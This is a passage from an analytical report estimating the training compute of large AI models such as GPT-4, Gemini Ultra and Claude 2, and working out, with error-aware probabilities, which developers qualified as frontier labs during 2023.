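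Epoch combined its hardware estimate with benchmark imputation to reach 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP for Gemini Ultra. If anything, this is probably too low. Patel and Nishball wrote in 2024 that Gemini Ultra had used similar or more compute than GPT-4 but had "an inferior architecture". If they were right, the model used compute inefficiently, and an estimate based on its benchmark scores would be too low. In *Google Gemini Eats The World* (August 2023), they had predicted that Google would exceed GPT-4's pretraining compute fivefold by the end of the year, reaching about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. But that was a forecast about Google's plans, and they didn't repeat the number in 2024.

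Epoch AI's extrapolation from GPT-3 gives 4 to 8 × 10^25 FLOP for December 2023, so it doesn't settle the matter either. I think 5 × 10^25 is a reasonable figure, but the true one could well be twice as high. Doubling it would raise the factor-of-ten line for December from 5 × 10^24 to 10^25, exactly the compute that Inflection AI announced for Inflection-2.

### Estimating compute from cost

Executives who won't discuss chips or data will sometimes mention what a model cost. Dividing the cost by the price of renting a chip for an hour gives chip-hours, and the hardware method does the rest:

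C = (cost / price per chip-hour) × 3,600 × peak FLOP/s × utilization.

Epoch AI estimated that Mistral Large, which the French startup Mistral AI released in February 2024, took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Epoch based the estimate on the known cost of training and the rental prices of Scaleway, a French cloud provider.

For a rough conversion between dollars and compute, suppose the chips were H100s, with a 16-bit peak of 990 trillion FLOP/s, running at 40% utilization. In an analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI treats $2 an hour as the general price of an H100. At that price, each dollar buys half an hour of one chip, or about 7 × 10^17 FLOP, so 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP costs about $15 million. Epoch AI also allows for prices from $1.50 to $3 in that analysis, and across that range, with utilization between 30% and 50%, $15 million could have bought anything from 5 × 10^24 to 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

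Even an exact cost leaves a threefold range in the compute estimate, and it is often unclear what the cost includes. Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4's final training run cost $40 million in electricity and in the value the hardware lost during training. Renting from a cloud company costs about twice as much on average. The hardware cost $90 million when experiments and failed attempts are included, and buying the whole cluster would have cost $800 million. Mistaking the $800 million for a rental bill would overstate GPT-4's compute about tenfold.

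A subtler error is to count experiments as part of the final training run. An executive who says what a model cost may mean the final run alone or all the compute used to develop the model. Cottier and colleagues put that total at 1.2 to 4 times the compute of the final run, with a median of 2.2.

Two models with published costs and hardware records let us test how well cost predicts compute. BigScience, which built BLOOM, used 1.16 million A100-hours for the final run and reported a cost of $3 million, including experiments. Cottier and colleagues would have expected the final run to cost $1.99 million based on cloud prices, or $1.71 per chip-hour. Dividing $3 million by that price gives 1.75 million chip-hours, about 50% more than the final run used. For OPT-175B, a Meta model from 2022, Meta's training log implies a cost of $1.98 million, against $1.5 million from cloud prices, so an estimate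 of compute from cost would have been about a third too high. Those are good results for such a crude method, but both projects kept unusually open records.

Companies tend to be vaguer. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch AI had only Anthropic's comment that training had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars". It used this to estimate 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, with a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26. The top of that range is about nine times the bottom, which makes it nearly as wide as the band in a factor-of-ten rule.

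### Claude 2

Claude 2, which Anthropic released in July 2023, is the hardest of the four models to estimate. There is no leak comparable to those for GPT-4 and PaLM 2, so both the counting method and the hardware method lack the data they need. Benchmark imputation is the only other method Epoch AI describes, so any precise figure for Claude 2 most likely comes from its test scores.

Test scores are plentiful. Epoch AI's *Claude 2* page gives the model 120 points on an index that combines more than 42 benchmarks. But imputing training compute from scores is least reliable in cases like this one, where the model dates from 2023, the developer is secretive and there are no hardware details to combine with the scores.

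In April 2024, Epoch's staff were still reluctant to estimate training compute for models whose developers gave no figure. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) lists models that might be large but had no confirmed compute, including Claude 3, in a separate table. Anthropic ranked higher among developers when these models were counted, so it evidently had several.

A later model's training compute gives a rough upper limit for an earlier one. Claude 2 isn't among the 33 models that Epoch AI lists at 10^25 FLOP or more, although Epoch also names 22 others that it can't rule out. Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, is listed at 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That figure is imputed too, but Epoch adds that the model is "known to be similar in training compute to GPT-4". Claude 2 came out eight months earlier, so if Anthropic's largest runs grew four- to fivefold a year, like the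 industry's, it would have taken about 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

This is a guess based on a trend, and a single company's training compute doesn't grow smoothly from one model to the next. Anthropic might have reused most of an earlier model for Claude 2, or increased compute by an unusually large amount for Claude 3.

Anthropic seems to have had enough hardware to reach the threshold of 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of GPT-4's compute. In August 2023, Patel and Nishball named Anthropic among a handful of companies with access to more than 20,000 A100s or H100s. At 40% utilization, 20,000 A100s would do that much computation in just over nine days. Anthropic may not have had that many chips when it trained Claude 2, but a fifth of them would have reached the threshold in under seven weeks.

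Training Claude 2 likely took more than 2 × 10^24 FLOP and probably less than 10^25. The lower figure was the factor-of-ten threshold when the model came out. The December threshold, 5 × 10^24, is close to the middle of that range.

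## Allowing for error and handling disputed estimates

Whether a lab qualifies under a factor-of-ten rule depends on the ratio between its largest training run and the record run, and outsiders usually have to estimate both. Suppose a lab's largest run is estimated at 4 × 10^24 FLOP. With GPT-4 as the record, at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is 2.1 × 10^24, so the lab seems to have almost twice the compute it needs. But if each estimate could be off by a factor of ten, the chance that the lab qualifies is only about 63%.

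### Epoch AI's confidence classes

Epoch AI labels most entries in its database with how far off the estimate may be. Each label stands for a 90% interval, which should contain the true value nine times out of ten.

| Label | 90% interval | Typical basis | Range around 4 × 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | within 3 times | The developer reported the details, or only utilization is missing | 1.3 × 10^24 to 1.2 × 10^25 |
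| Likely | within 10 times | Some further detail is ambiguous | 4 × 10^23 to 4 × 10^25 |
| Speculative | within 31 times | Credible ranges for unreported hardware and training time | 1.3 × 10^23 to 1.2 × 10^26 |

Epoch labels the precision of each estimate according to the assumptions it needs. An estimate that assumes a utilization rate can still be in the most precise class, because utilization usually falls within a narrow range of 30–50%. The MedBERT paper, which describes a medical language model, reports a week of training on one V100 chip but not the number format. The format could change the compute estimate fourfold, so Epoch uses MedBERT as an example of the middle class.

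These classes are fairly crude. A total that the developer published gets the same label as a much less certain one based on a guess at utilization. The label also describes the most uncertain of three values (compute, parameters and dataset size), so a low-confidence label can reflect doubt about parameters or dataset size, although Epoch AI notes that compute is typically the most uncertain. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the labels have stood for 90% intervals only since June 2024, so many models from 2023 probably got their labels under an earlier, looser definition.

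Epoch's documentation gives GPT-4 as an example of the "Speculative" class, because the estimate relies on secondhand reports of the hardware and training time. Taken literally, the label means that GPT-4 took between 6.8 × 10^23 and 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Neither end of that range is believable, since the bottom is less than Meta used for Llama 2 70B and the top is more than xAI used for Grok 4 two years later.

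Epoch AI doesn't always label its GPT-4 estimate "speculative". In its list of models above 10^25 FLOP, it labels that estimate "low-precision" and keeps "speculative" for models such as Claude Opus 4. The list's three labels look like new names for the same classes, which would put GPT-4 in the class with a tenfold margin of error. The list's ranges for specific models are much narrower than the labels suggest. Epoch thinks Opus 4 probably took between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP, whereas a 31-fold interval around its central estimate would run from about 5 × 10^24 to 5 × 10^27.

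A margin of error of a factor of three in either direction seems about right for GPT-4's training compute. The leaked hardware figures give a margin of only about 1.6, but the leak could be wrong. Extrapolating from GPT-3, using growth rates known before GPT-4 came out, doesn't rely on the leak and gives a margin of roughly three.

Any error in the estimate of GPT-4's training compute shifts the factor-of-ten line by the same proportion. With a threefold interval, the line for most of 2023 was somewhere between 7 × 10^23 and 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. With a 31-fold interval, it could have been as low as 7 × 10^22 or as high as 6.5 × 10^25, three times the estimate for GPT-4.

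### Working out the probability

Compute estimates come from multiplying uncertain numbers, such as chip count, hours and utilization, so it makes sense to treat their errors as factors. Analysts usually assume that the errors are lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the error follows a bell curve. Under that assumption, an estimate is as likely to be three times too high as three times too low.

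For the lab at 4 × 10^24 FLOP, the calculation has four steps.

1. The estimated ratio of the lab's compute to GPT-4's is 0.19, and its base-10 logarithm is −0.72. The line is at a ratio of 0.1, or −1. The lab is therefore 0.28 orders of magnitude above the line.
2. A 90% interval on a bell curve extends 1.645 standard deviations either side of the middle. A tenfold interval is one order of magnitude either way, so its standard deviation is 1 / 1.645 ≈ 0.61.
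3. Both estimates have that error. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the ratio is √(0.61² + 0.61²) ≈ 0.86.
4. The lab is 0.28 / 0.86 ≈ 0.33 standard deviations above the line. On a bell curve, that corresponds to a probability of 63%.

In general, the probability is

P = Φ( (log10(C_lab / C_max) + w) / √(σ_lab² + σ_max²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, w is the width of the band in orders of magnitude, and the two σ's are the standard deviations of the estimates on a logarithmic scale. The table repeats the calculation for other intervals.

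| Error in the lab's estimate | GPT-4 within 3 times | GPT-4 within 10 times | GPT-4 within 31 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 68% | 62% |
| Within 3 times | 75% | 66% | 62% |
| Within 10 times | 66% | 63% | 60% |
| Within 31 times | 62% | 60% | 59% |

Better evidence helps only modestly because the lab is so close to the threshold. Narrowing both intervals from tenfold to threefold raises the probability from 63% to 75%, and narrowing them to twofold raises it to 86%. Learning the lab's exact compute makes almost no difference if GPT-4's figure could be off by a factor of 31.

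Falcon-180B is a real case of this kind. Its compute, 3.76 × 10^24 FLOP, is 1.8 times the threshold. TII published that figure, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the estimate of GPT-4's compute. The chance that Falcon-180B had at least a tenth of GPT-4's compute is 81% if the interval for GPT-4 is threefold, and 61% if it is 31-fold. If the leak about GPT-4 is right, Falcon-180B qualifies at every combination of chips, training time and utilization considered earlier.

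Larger errors always move the probability toward 50%, so they raise the chance of qualifying for a lab whose estimate is below the line. In December 2023, Gemini Ultra raised the line to 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which left a lab with an estimate of 4 × 10^24 20% short. Its chance of qualifying was 41% with threefold intervals and 46% with tenfold ones. Those figures assume that Gemini Ultra was the largest run. With threefold intervals, there is an 18% chance that GPT-4 was larger, which would raise the line and slightly reduce the lab's chance.

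### Errors that two estimates share

The calculation so far assumes that the errors in the two estimates are independent. If an analyst uses the same method for both, some of the error is shared and cancels out of the ratio. Suppose someone assumes 40% utilization for two runs that really had 30%. Both totals are a third too high, but their ratio is correct.

A shared error of this kind changes the standard deviation of the ratio to

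√(σ_lab² + σ_max² − 2ρσ_lab σ_max),

where ρ is the correlation between the errors, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for errors that always move together. With tenfold intervals and ρ = 0.5, the lab's chance of qualifying rises from 63% to 68%. At ρ = 0.9 it is 85%, and at ρ = 1 it is certain. For a lab estimated to be below the line, shared errors would make exclusion more certain in the same way.

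Two estimates share more error when they rely on the same kind of evidence. GPT-4's figure comes from leaked hardware details, and any figure for Claude 2 would come mostly from test scores, so those two share very little error. Claude 2 and Gemini Ultra share more, because Epoch's estimate for Gemini Ultra also relied partly on test scores.

Sometimes a developer states the ratio itself, as Inflection AI did when it said Inflection-2.5 used 40% of GPT-4's compute. If the company knew GPT-4's true compute, Inflection-2.5 would qualify against GPT-4 regardless of the exact figure. If the company relied on an outside estimate, Inflection-2.5 would fall below a tenth of GPT-4's compute only if that estimate was less than a quarter of the true figure.

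Labs on the same list are all measured against the same estimate of GPT-4's training compute, so an error in that estimate moves the threshold for all of them at once. Suppose five labs are each estimated at 4 × 10^24 FLOP with a tenfold interval, and the GPT-4 figure also has a tenfold interval. Each lab has a 63% chance of qualifying, so on average about three do. If the five outcomes were independent, there would be a 10% chance that all five qualified and a less than 1% chance that none did. Accounting for the shared error raises those chances to 28% and 9%. A forecast of the number of frontier labs that treats each lab separately will therefore overstate the chance that some qualify and others don't.

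### The correction about Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Developers occasionally dispute an outside figure. In February 2025 Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes the newsletter One Useful Thing, described Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3 as the first of a new generation of models, trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic then contacted Mollick, who added a note that Claude 3.7 Sonnet "would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model" and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, and that future models would be much bigger. He also revised the article to call it an advanced model rather than one of the new generation. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, quoted the note on March 2.

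The correction gives only a rough upper limit on the training compute, not a total. Epoch AI's range for the model, based on that cost, already ends at 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, so Anthropic's remark about 10^26 doesn't narrow it.

A single remark to a newsletter writer still moved Anthropic from comfortably inside the factor-of-ten band to probably outside it. Epoch puts Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, which raised the line to 4.6 × 10^25. If Mollick's first description had been right, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have had at least twice the compute it needed. On Epoch's central estimate of 3.4 × 10^25, it was about a quarter short, as was the slightly larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With threefold intervals, the chance that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the line is 37%.

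### Anthropic's statements of December 2026

On December 4, 2026, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published an article on the company's pretraining loss record and training compute, in reply to a similar disclosure by OpenAI. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that set new performance records. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (凤凰网, 2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the same that day and added that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude.

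People soon read more into this than Anthropic had claimed. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, took it to mean that Anthropic's frontier models mostly use no more than 10^26. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about the scale of training runs, replied by pointing to McCandlish's wording, which is limited to most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026.

That wording leaves out every model from before 2026 and every model Anthropic hasn't released. "Most" also allows exceptions, which could well be the largest models. Nesov thinks the statement is consistent with more than 10^26 FLOP for Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, the company's top models, and probably for Opus 5.5. Nesov guesses that the later Opus 4 models, and possibly Opus 5.0, were below the ceiling. "Most" could also describe fewer training runs than it seems to, because a company can release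 several models built on one pretraining run, and Epoch would count those once.

McCandlish clarified on Twitter that the statement's totals include post-training and reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, as backslashN notes. A ceiling on pretraining alone would have left the amount of Anthropic's additional reinforcement learning unknown.

Nesov's own earlier estimate, for example, was too high. Nesov put the initial training of the Opus 4 models at 3 × 10^26 operations, or about 50,000 H100 chips' worth of compute, assuming that Anthropic had used 8-bit arithmetic. After the announcement, Nesov leaned toward 16-bit arithmetic and about 25,000 H100s. Half as many chips, each doing half as many operations per second, would do a quarter of the total, or 7.5 × 10^25 operations, which is under Anthropic's ceiling.

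The number format alone accounts for half of that correction on a logarithmic scale. A training run in 8-bit arithmetic can use twice as many FLOP as a 16-bit run on the same chips for the same time. Epoch AI does not adjust for this, so the correct totals for two labs can differ by a factor of two even if both used the same hardware equally well.

Test scores can also make a training run look larger than it was. According to Radar Digital's account of Kaplan's article, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability tests. Kaplan uses these models to show how much reinforcement learning can improve a model without better pretraining. An outsider who inferred compute from the scores would have concluded that each model came from a bigger run than the one before. Epoch avoided this mistake for Claude 3.7 Sonnet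 by basing its estimate on cost.

Anthropic's statements don't contradict anything in Epoch's list of models above 10^25. The list has five Claude models:

| Model | Epoch AI's estimate (FLOP) | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.6 × 10^25 | Test scores |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 × 10^25 | Test scores |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10^25 | Cost |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.0 × 10^25 | Comparison with Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
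| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Comparison with other models |

Anthropic released all five in 2024 and 2025, so the December statements don't cover them. Only Opus 4 is above 10^26, and Epoch's range for it extends down to half that. If later Opus models were below 10^26, that is some reason to suspect that 1.5 × 10^26 is too high for Opus 4, but it isn't a correction. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, finds that Epoch has estimates for almost none of the leading models from the past year, so McCandlish's complaint must be mainly about other people's guesses.

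The statements are also slightly at odds with forecasts of model counts. In its median scenario, Epoch AI projected that about 30 models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027. Fewer of them will be Claude models than Anthropic's position might have suggested. But one developer's statement about most of its releases isn't enough to refute the projection.

None of this is a reason to lower the estimate for Claude 2. Anthropic credits recent algorithmic progress for the low totals of 2026, and that progress is not evidence of how efficiently it trained models in 2023. If the company was already more efficient than its rivals in 2023, an estimate from test scores would be too high. But fitting Epoch's curves to later models lowers the estimate, and nobody outside Anthropic knows which error is larger.

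### Why companies keep the figures secret, and the case for publishing them

Labs mostly keep training compute secret for competitive reasons. McCandlish accepted that publishing Anthropic's figures would have a competitive cost, but thought the subject had become too important for the company to stay silent, 凤凰网 reports. (Anthropic also wants lawmakers to use a lower compute threshold.)

Anthropic gave a similar reason for withholding other information a month earlier. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up research inside the company. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The same argument applies to training compute, though the redactions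 weren't specifically about it.

If a developer disclosed a model's training compute, rivals could learn about its methods and training data. If the model scored well with little compute, other labs would know that much better methods exist and are worth looking for. Outsiders can also make a rough guess at a model's active parameters from its price and speed. Dividing the training compute by six times that parameter count gives the approximate number of training tokens, at least for a model that had little reinforcement learning. This is an understandable reason for secrecy about a new model, but a much weaker one for secrecy about GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in 2022.

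Bachler (2026) argues in *AI leaders say they want transparency* that companies should have to publish the figure. AI has improved because companies use more compute and because researchers have found better methods, but outsiders can't tell how much each has contributed. If compute has driven most of the progress, it could slow down, because chips come from a handful of factories, data centers and power plants take years to build, and governments can restrict access to chips. Better methods don't have these limits, so progress that depends mainly on them could continue very quickly and leave governments little time to react.

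Ritchie points out that companies already know their training compute, because regulators require it, and could release it the same day. Safety tests and incident reports take time to set up. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for more openness in September 2026, but no model on Ritchie's timeline of leading models has a compute figure from its developer, and half of the models in the wider dataset have no estimate.

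Epoch considers its "Confident" figures accurate to within a factor of three. Both articles warn that its indirect estimates can be off by a factor of 30, which is true of the loosest class but overstates the error in a typical estimate. The missing models are a bigger problem than these errors.

A commenter on Ritchie's article objects that companies would count FLOP in different ways, and that an operation on an old chip isn't equivalent to one on a new system. The number-format problem shows this is fair. But a company could state the format and the stages of training along with the total, and a remaining twofold discrepancy would be far smaller than the error in most estimates of secret models.

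OpenAI and Anthropic have both released pretraining loss curves, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a measure of how the company allocates its compute, but outsiders can't work out the size of a particular run from either. For a list of the frontier labs of 2023, the most useful disclosure would be OpenAI's figure for the total compute used to train GPT-4, because it would determine the threshold for every other developer from March to December.

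### A rule for borderline cases

Epoch AI sensibly lists doubtful models separately. Besides the 33 models it puts at 10^25 FLOP or more, it names 22 that it thinks are below the threshold but "cannot confidently rule out". Some of these have an estimate whose interval includes the threshold. Others have no estimate, but rank well on leaderboards and come from developers with enough hardware to make a training run above the threshold plausible.

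Epoch applies this caution only to models it believes are below the threshold. Its main list includes Mistral Large, at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP with a "low-precision" label. If that label means a tenfold interval, the chance that the model passed 10^25 is 53%. Eight of the 33 models on the list have no compute figure. A list of frontier labs should apply the same caution on both sides of the threshold, so that a lab just above it gets the same label as one just below it.

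One workable rule is to include a lab if its probability of qualifying is at least 90%, exclude it if the probability is 10% or less, and otherwise list it under "cannot tell" with the probability next to its name. The cutoffs below take GPT-4 as the record and assume independent errors.

| Error in both estimates | Qualifies from | Cannot tell | Does not qualify up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 2 times | 4.5 × 10^24 | between the two | 9.8 × 10^23 |
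| Within 3 times | 7.0 × 10^24 | between the two | 6.3 × 10^23 |
| Within 10 times | 2.7 × 10^25 | between the two | 1.7 × 10^23 |

If estimates can be off by a factor of ten, the rule is nearly useless, because a lab would need a higher estimate than GPT-4's to qualify. If they can be off by a factor of three, a lab needs an estimate of about a third of GPT-4's compute, and the "cannot tell" group covers a little over one order of magnitude. That range is wide, but it fairly reflects how little outsiders know. A lab with no usable estimate can still go in the "cannot tell" group, without an assigned probability, if it had the hardware for a large enough run.

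Adding the probabilities also gives a better count of qualifying labs. If three labs are certain to qualify and two others have a 63% chance each, the expected number is about 4.3. This sum is valid even when the labs are measured against the same standard, although the range around the total then has to allow for the shared error. A forecasting question that needs a single Yes or No can still use the central estimate, with the probability published beside it to show how close the decision was.

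## Which developers qualified during 2023

By the central estimates, three developers qualified as frontier labs under the factor-of-ten rule at the end of April 2023, five in mid-September and three at the end of December. Only OpenAI and Google qualified on all three dates. SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, qualified on the first two, Anthropic and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) only on the second, and Inflection AI only on the third. Most of these results are uncertain, because a modest error in one estimate could change whether a developer qualified.

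For most of the year, the threshold was 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of GPT-4's estimated compute. Google's announcement of Gemini 1.0 Ultra on December 6 raised it to 5.0 × 10^24 FLOP.

### The developers and their largest runs

The estimates come from Epoch AI's table *Compute-intensive models*, except the one for Meta's first LLaMA model, which is calculated with the counting method as 6 × (65 × 10^9) × (1.4 × 10^12) ≈ 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP. If a developer has no entry above about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, that number serves as an upper limit. An asterisk marks an estimate that depends on information published after 2023.

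"Clear" means at least a 90% chance of qualifying, "miss" means 10% or less, and "borderline" means anything in between, with the chance given where there is an estimate to base it on.

| Developer | End of April (line 2.1 × 10^24) | Mid-September (line 2.1 × 10^24) | End of December (line 5.0 × 10^24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4, 2.1 × 10^25 (Speculative): clear | GPT-4: clear | GPT-4 Turbo, 2.2 × 10^25 (no class): clear |
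| Google and DeepMind | PaLM, 2.5 × 10^24 (Confident): borderline, 61% | PaLM 2, 7.3 × 10^24 (Likely): clear | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 5.0 × 10^25 (Speculative): clear |
| Anthropic | Claude, no estimate: borderline | Claude 2, 3.9 × 10^24 (Speculative): borderline, 61% | Claude 2: borderline, 45% |
| SenseTime | SenseChat, 3.9 × 10^24 (Speculative): borderline, 61% | SenseChat: borderline, 61% | SenseChat: borderline, 45% |
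| TII | Below 6 × 10^23: miss | Falcon-180B, 3.8 × 10^24 (Confident): borderline, 81% | Falcon-180B: borderline, 33% |
| Inflection AI | No model: miss | Inflection-1, about 1.0 × 10^24* (Speculative): miss | Inflection-2, 1.0 × 10^25 (Confident): borderline, 85% |
| Amazon | Below 6 × 10^23: miss | Below 6 × 10^23: miss | Titan, 4.8 × 10^24* (Likely): borderline, 49% |
| xAI | No model: miss | No model: miss | Grok-1, 2.9 × 10^24* (Likely): borderline, 36% |
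| Microsoft | Megatron-Turing NLG, 1.2 × 10^24 (no class): borderline, 19% | Megatron-Turing NLG: borderline, 19% | Megatron-Turing NLG: miss |
| Baidu | ERNIE 3.0 Titan, 1.0 × 10^24 (Confident): borderline, 15% | ERNIE 3.0 Titan: borderline, 15% | ERNIE 3.0 Titan: miss |
| Alibaba | Below 6 × 10^23: miss | Below 6 × 10^23: miss | Qwen-72B, 1.3 × 10^24 (Confident): miss |
| Meta | LLaMA-65B, 5.5 × 10^23 (counting method): miss | Llama 2 70B, 8.1 × 10^23 (Confident): miss | Llama 2 70B: miss |
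| Yandex | Below 6 × 10^23: miss | Below 6 × 10^23: miss | Below 6 × 10^23: miss |
| Hugging Face | BLOOM, below 6 × 10^23: miss | BLOOM: miss | BLOOM: miss |

The percentages are calculated with a threefold error in the compute estimates for GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini Ultra. A figure counts as exact if the developer published it or the numbers needed to calculate it. Other "Likely" estimates get a tenfold error, and other "Speculative" ones get a 31-fold error. PaLM 2 is an exception and gets a threefold error, because Google has said that it took more compute than PaLM, which sets a minimum for its compute. This gives PaLM 2 a 91% chance of qualifying in September, compared with 79% under a tenfold error.

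Inflection-1 did not meet the threshold of one tenth of GPT-4's training compute. Its developer reported in March 2024 that the model had used about 4%.

Some of these numbers weren't available in 2023. Amazon's depends on a talk one of its engineers gave in January 2024, and Grok-1's depends on a parameter count xAI released that March. Anyone compiling the list at the end of 2023 would have had to leave Amazon in the "cannot tell" group.

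The estimate of GPT-4's training compute seems to have changed very little. The Metaculus question *When will a Chinese AI Lab train a model* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023) equated 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP with about 10% of that compute. It opened on May 30, six weeks before SemiAnalysis published the leaked details of GPT-4's training. Unless someone edited the title later, the estimate came from other evidence and the leak matched it, which makes the figure a little more credible.

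### April and September

Google was only just above the threshold in April, by the estimate that PaLM used 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, 20% more than required. If George Hotz's figure of 3 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 is right, Google did not qualify. Google had also trained PaLM further on mathematics to make a model called Minerva, which brought the total to 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting that total as Google's largest run raises its chance of qualifying only from 61% to 65%.

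DeepMind qualified only because it had just merged with Google's other AI team. Its own largest language model, Gopher, used 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP, or 3% of GPT-4's compute.

Anthropic released its first Claude model in March, but Epoch has no entry for it above 6 × 10^23. If Anthropic's training compute grew 4.5-fold a year, as the record did, the estimate for Claude 2 in July implies about 2.4 × 10^24 for Claude in March. That figure is just above the threshold, but it is extrapolated from a speculative estimate.

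SenseTime is the least expected name on the list. It launched SenseChat on April 10, 2023, and said that it had a cluster of 27,000 chips. *Compute-intensive models* assumes that SenseTime used the whole cluster for 30 days at 30% utilization:

(5 × 10^18) × 0.3 × (30 × 86,400) ≈ 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

The entry includes a second estimate, based on the model's 180 billion parameters and an assumed 20 training tokens for each. This also gives 3.9 × 10^24. The match is mostly luck, because nobody outside the company knows how much of the cluster it used, for how long, or how much text it trained the model on. If SenseTime used half the cluster for three weeks, the total would be about 1.4 × 10^24 and the company would not qualify.

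By September, SenseChat, Claude 2 and Falcon-180B had training compute estimates within 4% of each other, so a list that used only the central estimates would treat them alike, even though the evidence for them is very different. TII published Falcon's total, so in Falcon's case only GPT-4's compute is in doubt. The only explanation in Claude 2's entry is a link to a calculation.

Epoch's 90% interval for GPT-4 is 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, much narrower than one would expect from the label "Speculative". The threshold was therefore probably between 8.2 × 10^23 and 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP. At the top of that range, OpenAI is the only lab with a qualifying estimate in April, and Google is the only other lab to qualify by September. At the bottom, Microsoft, Baidu and the South Korean company LG all qualify in April, and the estimate for Llama 2 in July is almost equal to the threshold.

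LG comes closer to the April threshold than Microsoft or Baidu. Epoch estimates the training compute of LG's EXAONE 1.0, announced in December 2021, at 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, or 81% of the threshold. But this estimate is for a version with 300 billion parameters, which LG was still training when it made the announcement.

### Amazon and xAI

Two more developers qualified briefly in the autumn but not on any of the three dates. Amazon's Titan, dated September 28, used 2.3 times the compute needed to qualify. Grok-1, from Elon Musk's company xAI, followed on November 4 with 1.4 times the compute needed. By the central estimates, Amazon was a frontier lab for about ten weeks and xAI for about a month, until Gemini Ultra raised the threshold above both models' compute.

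The evidence for Titan is fairly good. The model reportedly had 200 billion parameters and trained on 4 trillion tokens, and Amazon used 13,760 A100 chips for 48 days. The counting method gives 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, while the hardware method gives 5.3 × 10^24 at 30% utilization. The two estimates match if utilization was 27%, which is low but believable.

The date Amazon qualified is less certain. It had announced the Titan family in April but gave no details that would identify this model. If announcements count, Amazon arguably qualified five months earlier.

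The estimate for Grok-1 is weaker. xAI published benchmark results in which PaLM 2, Claude 2 and GPT-4 beat Grok-1, and said that models like GPT-4 did better because they were trained with much more data and compute. Epoch infers that Grok-1 used less compute than those three, and estimates 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP. Multiplying Epoch's figure for the dataset size, 6.2 trillion tokens, by six and by the roughly 78 billion parameters the model uses per token gives the same total, but this isn't an independent check because Epoch treats the dataset size as speculative too.

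### What Gemini Ultra changed

On December 5, eight developers had a central estimate above the threshold: OpenAI, Google, Inflection, Amazon, SenseTime, Anthropic, TII and xAI. Google's announcement of a model the next day left only OpenAI, Google and Inflection above it, although the other five developers' models had not changed.

Whether Amazon meets the new threshold depends on the method. The counting method puts it 4% below and the hardware method 7% above. A slightly lower estimate for Gemini Ultra would also put Amazon back above the threshold. The other developers would need a larger reduction in that estimate. SenseTime and Anthropic would qualify if Gemini Ultra used no more than 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP, TII if it used no more than 3.8 × 10^25, and xAI if it used no more than 2.9 × 10^25.

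An error in the other direction threatens Inflection AI, which has only twice the compute it needs.

The labs' chances of qualifying in December 2023 add up to about 4.9, so the expected number of frontier labs at the end of the year was about five. A Yes-or-No ruling on each lab by its central estimate gives only three. Another five developers are just below the threshold, each with a 33% to 49% chance of qualifying, and on average about two of them would qualify.

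The threshold also depends on whether the rule counts models that were announced but not yet released. Google announced Gemini Ultra in December but opened it to the public only in February 2024. If the rule counts only released models, the largest run at the end of December is GPT-4 Turbo's, at 2.2 × 10^25. The threshold is then 2.2 × 10^24, and all eight developers stay on the list, with Google qualifying through PaLM 2.

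Anthropic's absence was short in any case. Claude 3 Opus, released on March 4, 2024, has an estimated training compute more than three times the December threshold. Anthropic would therefore be missing from a list for January 2024 but included in one for April, which suggests that a list for a single day is a poor guide to which developers were keeping up. Anthropic had also released Claude 2.1 in November 2023, but Epoch gives no figure from which to determine whether Anthropic stayed on the list throughout.

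### Wider bands and fixed lines

Changing the width of the band has a much larger effect than any likely error in the estimates.

| Rule | End of April | Mid-September | End of December |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least a tenth of the record | 3 developers | 5 | 3 |
| At least a hundredth of the record | at least 9 | at least 15 | at least 21 |
| At least 10^25 FLOP | 1 | 1 | 3 |

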